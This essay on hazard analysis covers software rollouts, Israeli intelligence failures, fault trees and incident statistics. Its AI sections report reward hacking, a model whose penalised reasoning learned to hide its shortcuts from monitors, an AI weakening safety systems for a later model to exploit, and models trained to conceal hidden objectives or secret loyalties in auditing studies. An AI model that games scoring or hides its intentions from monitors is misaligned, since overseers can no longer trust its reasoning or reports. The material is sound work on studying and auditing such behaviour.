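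The update spread so widely because CrowdStrike sent this kind of file to all its customers at once. Customers could delay new versions of the software itself, but not these files. The company has since begun releasing them in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive. If the faulty file had gone first to 1 per cent of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could have stopped there. But a staged release makes the other 99 per cent wait longer for protection, and attackers may use the delay. It is therefore sensible to keep the delay short for a file that blocks an attack already under way and make it longer for a routine one.

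### A penalty that hid what it was meant to stop

AI developers often train a model by automatically scoring its work and adjusting the model towards higher scores. The model may then learn to take shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a monitor that reads a model's visible reasoning can catch such shortcuts far better than one that sees only its actions and answers. They also warned that training a model to have innocent-looking reasoning could lead it to hide its intentions while still taking the shortcuts.

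This happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's visible reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The table sets the starting level of shortcuts at 100 and shows the calculated numbers that the model took with and without mentioning them.

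| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts the model did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Frequency of shortcut-related terms in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

Signs of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, and the number taken silently roughly quadrupled, though these counts treat each sign as one shortcut, which is only approximately right. Meanwhile, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often in the model's reasoning, so someone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have thought the problem had more than halved. The terms declined much more than the number of shortcuts mentioned, which suggests that the model wrote less even about those it did mention.

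To see why the penalty had this effect, suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 6 on average, and a shortcut that shows up in the reasoning loses 3 points.

| What the model does | Score with a penalty of 3 | Score with a penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 7 | 2 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 6 | 6 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 10 | 10 |

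Silence scores highest in both columns, so a harsher penalty does not make honesty the best choice. Only a penalty that also applies to unmentioned shortcuts could do that. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

The penalty made the model's reasoning less reliable as evidence because the wording now affected the model's score. Before, a model gained nothing by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning, so a mention was a useful clue and its absence was mildly reassuring. Once leaving out a shortcut improved the score, a missing mention could mean either that the model had taken no shortcut or that it had learned not to mention one. The penalty therefore also weakened monitors that relied on the reasoning but played no part in the penalty.

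The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures may not carry over to other models. The cause is fairly clear, though, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run made after Google had removed the reasoning from view.

In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training models directly against its monitors or using the monitors' output as a training signal. Google therefore gives up an obvious way to correct bad behaviour that a monitor has found, though it can still use the findings to repair the training tasks that made shortcuts possible. Mowshowitz thinks such restraint has mostly protected visible reasoning so far, but that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure from other parts of training.

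### Treating safeguards as possible hazards

Designers should include safeguards in the hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Otherwise safeguards appear there only as ways to reduce risk. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case tried to list the safety systems whose own failure could lead to harm. In one of their scenarios, an AI model weakens the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff have come to rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness.

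A hospital might use a monitor that can switch off the AI agents running its appointments and medicine orders. An analyst would normally ask how often the monitor misses a dangerous action, but could also ask what harm it might cause. A false alarm at night could harm patients by stopping their medicine orders. An intruder who gained control of the monitor might be able to read everything the agents handle, and a faulty update could stop all of them at once. If developers also trained the agents to avoid setting off the monitor, the absence of an alarm would be weaker evidence that the agents were acting safely. To reduce these risks, the hospital might keep a manual ordering system ready, update the monitor on one ward first, and keep its alarms out of the agents' training.

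With 20 safeguards and 30 threats, there are 600 combinations to check for a safeguard that worsens a threat, plus 190 pairs of safeguards that might interfere with each other. At an hour each, one person would need about 20 weeks. The whole DeepMind review, which covered much more, took six people about a day a week for three months. An organisation with less time could start with the safeguards that can lock people out, that control other systems or that run everywhere at once.

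The analysis also delays protection, and it will find some drawback in almost every safeguard. Rejecting every safeguard that has one would leave the original threats in place, so someone still has to compare the harm prevented with the harm caused. That comparison will be unreliable if the threat model is wrong. Short could have fully described the danger of bunching aircraft and still bunched them, because he did not expect an air raid.

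## Warnings dismissed because they did not fit the assumed threat

Once a defence is in place, people also use the threat model to interpret reports. They tend to act on reports that fit the model and find innocent explanations for the rest. Israeli intelligence officers did this before the surprise attacks of October 1973 and October 2023, although some of their colleagues had warned them both times. Before the 2023 attack, they also had a copy of the enemy's plan.

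### How an assumption absorbs contrary reports

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a neighbouring force is preparing an invasion at 1 per cent. A sentry then reports a drill near the border. The analyst would expect such a drill 90 per cent of the time if an invasion were coming, and 30 per cent if the force were only showing off. The report should therefore triple the odds of an invasion, from 1:99 to 3:99, or a chance of about 3 per cent. It may be reasonable to do very little about a chance that small.

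If four more independent reports arrive, the odds triple each time and reach 243:99, or 71 per cent. But an analyst who judges each report against the original 1 per cent and files it away as unconvincing will never get past 3 per cent.

An analyst can also decide that the neighbour always drills for show. On that assumption, a drill is just as likely without an invasion as with one, so the odds of invasion stay at 1:99 however many reports come in. Engineers overseeing an AI system could make the same mistake if they blamed every strange action on a software bug.

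Analysts are sometimes right to explain a report away. Armies do hold drills for show, and five sentries who watch the same drill provide about as much evidence as one. But a dismissal is suspect when the analyst cannot name anything a sentry might see that would count against the innocent explanation.

### The conception of 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Israel's army relied heavily on reservists, who needed time to reach the front. The Agranat Commission (1974), an official inquiry led by the head of Israel's Supreme Court, blamed the surprise partly on "obdurate adherence" to what intelligence officers called the conception. It consisted of two assumptions:

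- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force.
- Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

Because the second assumption was that Syria would not go to war without Egypt, an officer who thought Egypt's air force was too weak could dismiss signs of war from Syria as well.

The conception also rested on a misjudgment of what Egypt wanted. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, explain that Israeli intelligence expected Egypt to stay out of a war it could not win. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had the more limited aim of forcing Israel to negotiate over the Sinai Peninsula, which did not require defeating the Israeli army.

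About 21 hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence received a message that Soviet diplomats and their families were leaving Syria. The message firmly indicated that an attack was imminent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. The same newspaper's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes testimony that an officer had got into trouble for raising the alarm.

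The head of military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, announced at about 04.30 that war would begin at 18.00 that day. It began at 14.00, so the army had nine and a half hours to prepare instead of thirteen and a half. JTA's *Nation stunned by Agranat Committee report* noted at the time that Zeira had earlier firmly promised the army advance warning. That promise was supposed to protect Israel if the conception was wrong, but the officers responsible for keeping it believed in the conception, which made this a common-cause failure, the term also used for Fukushima's generators.

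The commission called for the dismissal of Zeira and three other intelligence officers. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, it also criticised the country's reliance on a single body for intelligence assessments.

### The worst case planned for Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel in which about 1,200 people died and the attackers took 251 hostages. The Israeli military had assumed that Hamas neither wanted a large-scale war nor was preparing for one, according to the official summary quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack*. Officers thought Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting, and doubted that it could mount a big attack.

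The army's regional headquarters, Southern Command, had planned for a worst case of about 70 infiltrators. Accounts of the military's inquiries differ on the expected number of crossing points. Journalist Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* gives two, while Ynet's *What we've learned* gives four to eight.

| | Planned worst case | 7 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | About 70 | 1,175 in the first wave, and 5,000 to 5,500 in all |
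| Crossing points | Two, or four to eight | More than 100 |

The first wave alone was 17 times the size of the planned worst case, and only 671 soldiers faced it. The total number of attackers is less certain. Ynet reports 5,500 armed men, but an AFP report on SpaceWar gives more than 5,000 people, some of whom may not have been fighters.

Israel had built a barrier along the border, above and below ground, with sensors and remote-controlled guns. Zitun reports that confidence in the barrier led commanders to station fewer troops there. The barrier also displaced the threat, because Hamas planned an attack over the surface after Israel had blocked its tunnels. The attackers quickly disabled the sensors. Fighting in the area around the Paga outpost killed 18 soldiers. Troops at the outpost had concentrated on disturbances at the fence and had not trained adequately for a large raid, according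 to a 2026 inquiry described in Ynet's *IDF probe*.

Because of this assumption, Israeli intelligence even collected less of the evidence that might have corrected it. Hanauer and Connell report that in 2021 Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, cut its staff covering Gaza and stopped collecting there overnight and at weekends. It also stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios because its officers considered this a waste of effort. The attack came early on a Saturday, and the attackers used hand-held radios to coordinate it.

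### The observers and the captured plan

Israeli soldiers who watched the Gaza border through cameras, most of them young women, reported that Hamas's elite fighters were rehearsing attacks on replicas of Israeli villages, observation posts and a tank. They saw people approach the fence with maps, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. Superiors once told them the people were farmers. A senior commander threatened one observer with a court martial for talking "nonsense".

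In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 reported that Hamas battalions were practising twice a week to seize Israeli villages, and judged that they were preparing for a real attack. A senior officer called the scenario completely imaginary. Hanauer and Connell found that officials treated the individual reports as outliers.

Israeli intelligence also had the plan, which it called Jericho Wall. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* dates an early, more conceptual version to 2018 and a detailed, 40-page one to May 2022. In the detailed version, Hamas would attack on a sabbath or holiday, use drones to knock out cameras and communications, and then overrun villages and bases, and the real attack followed this plan closely.

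Most senior officers who discussed the plan took it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build. In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, a senior operations officer, ordered preparations based on it, but nobody carried them out. A Southern Command document from that November had only one page, out of roughly 60, on the possibility of a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid". Some senior officers who studied the plan in the year before the war did not know that its core dated from 2018, so they did not realize how long Hamas had been working on it. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, did not learn of the plan until after the war had started. Israel Hayom's *Inside Oct 7's fateful hours* (2025) reports that another senior general, Binder, had not known of it either and had prepared for rockets and small infiltrations.

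A few hours before the attack, dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. They had done the same in earlier exercises, so commanders thought this was probably another one. Finkelman, who by then led Southern Command, had concluded in 2022 that Hamas could surprise Israel by disguising an attack as a drill. According to Zitun, Finkelman himself fell for this deception in a phone call at 3 a.m.

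### What the inquiries concluded

The military's first inquiries, published in February 2025, claimed that nobody at any level had detected any sign of the attack, yet they listed at least ten warning signs that intelligence had missed over two years. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports that the inquiries also found that officers had never discussed what would happen if they were wrong about Hamas.

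In November 2025 a panel of former officers under the retired general Sami Turgeman concluded instead that the surprise had not come from a lack of information, and that proper analysis of direct intelligence could and should have led to an alert. *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (Lappin, 2025) reports that the panel reviewed 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. The warnings on record support its conclusion. So does the military's decision in October 2026 to honour a Unit 8200 officer known as "V." for having warned of a large surprise attack, which JNS reports in *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026).

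A separate panel under another retired general, Roni Numa, is examining how the military handled the captured plan. Numa said in July 2026 that Hamas's plans had lain "at our doorstep" for nearly a decade, according to Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*, but the panel had not published its findings by October. It cannot investigate politicians, although Hanauer and Connell put much of the blame on civilian leaders who moved intelligence resources from Gaza to other threats. On 25 November 2026, Israel's parliament gave initial approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a state commission with a wider remit. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) notes that the bill needs three more readings.

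### True signals among false ones

The American historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known explanation of such failures in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of the warnings before the Japanese attack. She used "signals" to mean evidence that pointed to the real attack, and "noise" to mean the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. Before an attack, analysts have to pick the signals out of the noise, and they tend to notice those that match what they already expect.

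The list of ten missed signs is weaker evidence than it looks, because both Israeli cases also involved false alarms or warnings about other threats. In spring 1973 Israel's chief of staff put forces on alert although Zeira thought war unlikely. No attack came, which made Zeira and the conception look reliable. In 2023 the General Staff's main worry about Gaza was an arsenal of some 15,000 rockets, and other officers were warning about Iran and Lebanon.

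A correct warning can look like a false alarm if the attacker postpones the attack. Ynet reports that Hamas postponed an attack planned for Passover 2023 after Halevi happened to spend the night at a base near the border, though the inquiries also found that Hamas wanted more time to prepare. An analyst who had predicted a Passover attack would have seemed wrong.

Wohlstetter's argument explains the missed SIM cards better than the captured plan. Officers had read the plan, given it a name and held meetings about it, so it was not lost among other reports. They rejected it because they thought Hamas was unable or unwilling to carry it out. They could have tested whether Hamas was able to, and Hanauer and Connell suggest that analysts should have done so by playing the plan through as a war game.

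### Whether such failures can be abolished

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is usually ambiguous and busy leaders have to interpret it using what they already believe. Procedures meant to prevent a repeat of one failure have side effects that can cause another. For example, an agency that lowers its threshold for warning will issue more false alarms, and people will stop listening.

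Suppose being caught unprepared would do 100 times as much harm as a full alert, and that the alert would prevent all of that harm. An alert is then worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 1 per cent. But if the chance is only just above that, about 99 alerts in 100 will not be followed by an attack. Commanders would be right to order every one of them, but their troops would probably stop taking them seriously.

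Israel could have taken some precautions in 2023, even though Betts is convincing that no procedure will catch every surprise. A commander can wake the troops without believing that an invasion is coming. One battalion commander who fought that day said that an hour's warning would have been enough to get all the soldiers outside and equipped and to close the roads. If a limited alert used a hundredth of the resources of a full one and prevented half the loss, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an invasion exceeded 1 in 5,000. Under those assumptions, even officers who were sure that the SIM cards meant another exercise could have justified a limited alert.

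### Appointed dissenters and red teams

After 1973, Israeli military intelligence followed the Agranat Commission's recommendation and set up a devil's-advocate unit to argue against accepted assessments. The unit still existed in 2023, but Hanauer and Connell report that it had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists.

The unit's head nevertheless challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet, in writing on 21 and 26 September 2023, in a speech on the 26th and in a presentation to the head of military intelligence on the 27th. Senior officers did not act on any of these warnings. The small staff was therefore not the main problem, and Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger unit would have persuaded those officers. The warning was also less specific than it now seems. He predicted that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. An officer could have accepted that prediction and still planned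 for 70 attackers.

The military also set up red teams that September to re-examine its assumptions about Hamas and the protests at the fence. The teams largely agreed with the prevailing view, and their further conclusions were due in November. Evidently, asking people to question a false assumption does not ensure that they will reject it.

Betts had warned that colleagues may discount an appointed devil's advocate because disagreeing is part of the job. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) provides some support for this. In this laboratory study, people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking in others than people assigned to disagree. But the observers and the officers in Unit 8200 were sincere, and their superiors dismissed them too. Their low rank may have counted against them as much as the assigned role counted against the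 devil's advocate.

Charles Schwenk's *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making* (1990) pooled laboratory experiments and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. But people in such experiments have to make a decision after hearing the criticism, whereas nobody in Israel had to make a new decision about the border after the September warnings.

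### What premortem experiments measured

In a premortem, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article, partly because it lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal. He cited 1989 research as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

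The research, *Back to the Future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, does not support so strong a claim. They asked people to explain events described as either past or future, and as either certain or merely possible. People gave longer explanations, with more concrete reasons, when told to treat the event as certain. Placing it in the past made little difference by itself. The experiments did not test whether people could foresee real failures.

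Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 with 178 people who evaluated a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. One group did a premortem, one criticised the plan, one listed its pros and cons, one listed only its cons, and one used no method. Everyone rated their confidence in the plan before and after. Confidence fell most in the premortem group, but no epidemic tested the plan, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence was justified.

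Research on intelligence reports has a similar gap. Hanauer and Connell cite a RAND study which found that reports written with structured methods, a category that includes devil's advocacy and red teams, covered a broader range of possible outcomes. That finding does not show whether readers acted differently.

A better experiment would give commanders a decision with real downsides, such as whether to move troops, and record what they chose before and after a premortem. Some of the warnings would have to be false, because a method that only made people nervous would increase alerts in every case, while a useful one would increase justified alerts more than needless ones. Organisations could keep a similar record of formal dissents, noting the decisions before and after each one and whether anyone carried out the later decision. Such a record would have shown that nobody carried out Finkelman's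 order of July 2022.

### Agreeing on a response in advance

Commanders can also decide before a warning arrives how they will respond to it. Southern Command could have had a rule that if dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards at night, the companies on the border would get up and man their positions. They could then have done so without anyone having to persuade a general at 3 a.m. that Hamas wanted war. Several AI developers have adopted rules of this type, committing to stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability.

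The SIM-card rule would have woken the troops for several harmless exercises before the attack. Hamas might also have noticed and set off alerts on purpose to tire the soldiers or study their response. Such a rule only works for signs that somebody has thought to list.

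## What hazard lists leave out and how to search further

Safety plans are full of lists, such as a nuclear plant's design-basis accidents or the warning signs that a rule like the one for SIM cards needs. Nobody can see what is missing from a list just by reading it. A careful reader can allow for gaps, but psychologists have found that people greatly underestimate how much is missing.

### A car that will not start

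Engineers often analyse hazards by drawing a fault tree. They put an unwanted event, such as a release of radioactivity, at the top and branch down to its possible causes, then to the causes of those. They estimate how likely each cause is and combine the estimates into a probability for the event at the top. Leaving a cause out of the tree has the same effect on the result as giving it a probability of zero.

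Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice missing branches in a fault tree for a familiar problem, a car that fails to start. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures each category in the tree accounted for. The full tree had six main causes and a category called "all other problems", but some students saw the same tree with three of the six causes removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably did not cover all possibilities.

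Students who noticed that causes were missing should have added those causes' share to "all other problems". The table's last column shows the combined share that people with the full tree gave to the missing causes and "all other problems". The figures come from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*.

| Who judged | Causes removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the gap |
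|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

When a car's fault tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, students mostly blamed the causes it still showed, and the share they attributed to the battery rose from 26 to 43 per cent. In a second experiment, people given a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail at all. An incomplete list can therefore make the whole system look safer.

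The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent for students with the same shortened tree. They still overlooked more than half of it, and only 29 mechanics took part. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not fully adjust.

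Managers make the same mistake about their own industry. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a 1988 study in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo gave hospitality managers a fault tree with six of the twelve causes in one branch removed. The managers assigned very little of the removed causes' probability to "all other".

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. People may not think of causes they cannot see, which psychologists call an availability effect. They may find the categories ambiguous and count a missing cause under a category that is still there. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Availability also affects judgments outside the laboratory. Slovic and colleagues cite research in which flood-plain managers seemed to treat the largest recent flood as the worst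 they had to worry about.

When the full tree named the starting system, ignition and mischief, students attributed 39 per cent of failures to these three causes combined, so they knew about them but did not think of them unprompted. An organisation could therefore ask several people to list hazards separately, before anyone sees a draft, and then merge their lists. This can bring out hazards that someone in the organisation knows about, but not those that nobody there has heard of.

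### Estimating how often something new will happen

An organisation's incident record can show roughly how often to expect something new. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, a colleague in wartime codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a kind not yet seen is

chance of a new kind ≈ *n*₁/*N*

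where *N* is the number of incidents so far and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a chemical plant has recorded 200 incidents, and 12 kinds have occurred once. The estimate is 12/200, or 6 per cent. If the plant has 50 incidents next year, about three of them should be of kinds that are not in its record.

This works because the next incident is in nearly the same position as a report drawn at random from the 200, except that there are 200 earlier reports to compare it with instead of 199. If you draw a report at random, the chance that none of the other 199 describes the same kind of incident is 12 in 200, because 12 of the reports describe a kind that occurred only once.

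The algebra gives the same result. Let *p* be the chance that any given incident is of a particular kind. The chance that the next incident is of this kind and that none of the previous *N* were is *p*(1−*p*)^*N*. Summing this over all kinds gives the chance that the next incident is of a new kind. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of *Np*(1−*p*)^(*N*−1), and dividing by *N* leaves the sum of *p*(1−*p*)^(*N*−1). The two sums differ only in the exponent, so we can estimate the chance of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by *N*, without knowing how many kinds exist or how likely each one is.

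The 6 per cent figure is an estimate. If another eight kinds of incident have occurred exactly twice, its standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1 to 11 per cent. The estimate also depends on how people sort the incidents. An analyst who files leaking seals and worn bearings together as "pump failures" will count fewer kinds that occurred once and get a lower estimate, although the plant is no safer.

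The calculation assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones. If the plant installs a new process, its old record may be a poor guide to what can go wrong next. The assumption also fails for attacks, because adversaries adapt to the defence. Suppose a quarter of next year's incidents are attacks and every attacker uses a new method. If the estimate of 6 per cent still holds for the accidents, the chance that an incident is new rises to about 30 per cent.

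The estimate also does not measure severity, since a spilled bucket and an explosion each count as one incident. Suppose one incident in 10,000 is a particular kind of disaster. A record of 200 incidents has a 98 per cent chance of not including it, and it accounts for only 0.01 percentage points of the 6 per cent. Two plants with the same estimate could therefore face very different dangers.

A related calculation estimates the number of missed hazards before any incidents have happened. Suppose two teams search a design separately, one finding 20 hazards and the other 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, the total is 30, and five are on neither list. This assumes the teams search independently. Teams with the same training tend to miss the same hazards, so the true number missing is probably higher.

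### Looking for hazards when nothing has broken

Some accidents are hard to anticipate with a fault tree because they arise from how parts of a system affect each other. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. They also describe dams and levees that made floods rarer but encouraged so much building on flood plains that average yearly losses rose.

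Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, chose three methods for finding problems of this type. They decided against fault trees partly because a gradual loss of control over an AI system may have no clear triggering event.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram showing which people or components give commands to which others, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was harmful, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon. Then they work out why a controller might do this. At Three Mile Island, for example, an engineer looking only for broken parts would find the stuck valve but could miss the operators' harmful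 command to cut back the emergency cooling.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) applies similar thinking to a written description of how an organisation intends to run a system. Before the system exists, analysts can check whether each control has someone responsible for it, whether that person gets the information they need, and whether different controllers will work together.

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study everyday work. They break the work into functions, record how each depends on the others, and ask what happens when several vary at once within their normal range. For example, a doctor's handwriting might be slightly unclear on an evening when the pharmacist is slightly rushed and the nurse is relying on the pharmacist's check. Each of these is ordinary, but together they could lead to a patient getting the wrong dose.

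### Applying the methods to an AI coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues used all three methods to study an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They invented a generic developer based on public documents from real companies, and assumed it already monitored its agents, restricted what they could do and had people review their code. They then looked for ways staff could still lose the ability to check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time.

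The STECA analysis found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published arrangements. The documents covered monitoring and technical barriers fairly thoroughly, but were much less clear about who was in charge. They named nobody to carry out four kinds of control:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the AI system
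- reporting incidents.

The documents also described barriers, such as lists of permitted commands, without identifying who wrote the rules behind them. They named someone who could temporarily expand the agent's deployment before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. In an emergency, staff at such a company might not know who could take away the agent's access.

These gaps are in public documents, and a real company may have filled them privately. Outsiders should still be able to check at least the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because Carlucci and colleagues link both to legal duties.

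One danger in the STPA analysis was that the safety team's order to stop an agent would come too late. Suppose a warning takes 30 minutes to reach the team, staff need 20 minutes to investigate it, and a manager takes 10 minutes to approve the order. An agent that makes one change a minute will have made 60 changes before the order is given, even though every person and program followed the procedure.

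The FRAM analysis identified four patterns, two of which concern the independence of human review. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation together with its code may only check that the two agree, without considering whether the code should do something else. The agent's code and tests also become part of the company's codebase, which reviewers use to judge what looks normal. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests meant to catch it may gradually develop the same bias. The other two patterns concern safeguards that fall out of date.

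FRAM is meant for work that analysts have watched, but Carlucci and colleagues relied only on published descriptions of how people are supposed to work. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to its monitors. The methods depend on judgment, so other analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings by likelihood or severity, and they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and patterns, and warn that this could have skewed which ones they considered.

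They do show that the methods find problems that tests of the model alone would miss, such as nobody having the authority to restrict its use. It is less clear whether the methods find the problems that matter most. To find out, separate teams could analyse the same system, one using STPA and the other a fault tree, then compare both lists with what later went wrong.

### What AI safety benchmarks test

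Most testing of AI models relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions with a scoring method. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and sorts them by whether people are aware of the risks being tested and how well people understand those risks.

| Category | Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
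| Known knowns | Risks that researchers have confirmed and defined in advance | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that researchers expect but do not fully understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented in other research but largely ignored in safety tests | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 |

Benchmarks for known knowns make up 81 per cent of the total. A typical example is a fixed set of prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Benchmarks for known unknowns often use automatically generated variations of such prompts. One of the two benchmarks for unknown unknowns had language models write the tests. The other let several models interact, which can reveal effects such as herding that do not appear when each model works alone.

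Unforeseen behaviour is probably less neglected than the figure of two suggests. A benchmark has to specify what it will score, so researchers looking for surprises may prefer a more open-ended search. It is more worrying that there are only five benchmarks for unknown knowns, because other researchers have already done much of the work. For instance, specialists have long studied how models perform worse on data unlike their training data, but few safety benchmarks test for it.

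Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with a statement of their blind spots, although writing one takes little effort. Without it, a reader may take a good score as evidence of general safety, much as the students took the shortened tree as nearly complete. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm, so most, like the Good–Turing estimate, count a minor failure and a serious one equally.

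### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors can look for flaws that a benchmark doesn't cover by talking to a model, studying its training data or examining its internal activity. To measure how well these methods work, researchers build a flaw into a model and challenge auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

Shah and colleagues describe an early test of this type, published by Marks and colleagues in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then looked for it. Several found it, but the only team without access to the training data did not. An outside auditor who can only chat with a model may therefore be much less likely to find a hidden objective than these results suggest.

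People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes giving the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. If the attempts were independent, five attempts would include at least one success about half the time. The agents may therefore have made similar mistakes, or the pooling step may have thrown away some right answers. Even the 42 per cent may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic developed them on the same game it used to test them.

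In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

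| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and results from a standard set of 106 test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and the best tool, in which a second model writes many varied prompts | 58.0% |

Most of the standard scenarios give the model an opportunity for serious sabotage. When the agent had the results of these scenarios, it detected a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with ordinary chat. But it detected a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. A list of scenarios can evidently distract an investigator from things that an open conversation would reveal.

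Success also depended on how the models had been trained. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training in keeping it secret. The tool added little with models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training in secrecy. Auditors of a real model would not know in advance which of these it resembled. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often underused a useful tool or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence.

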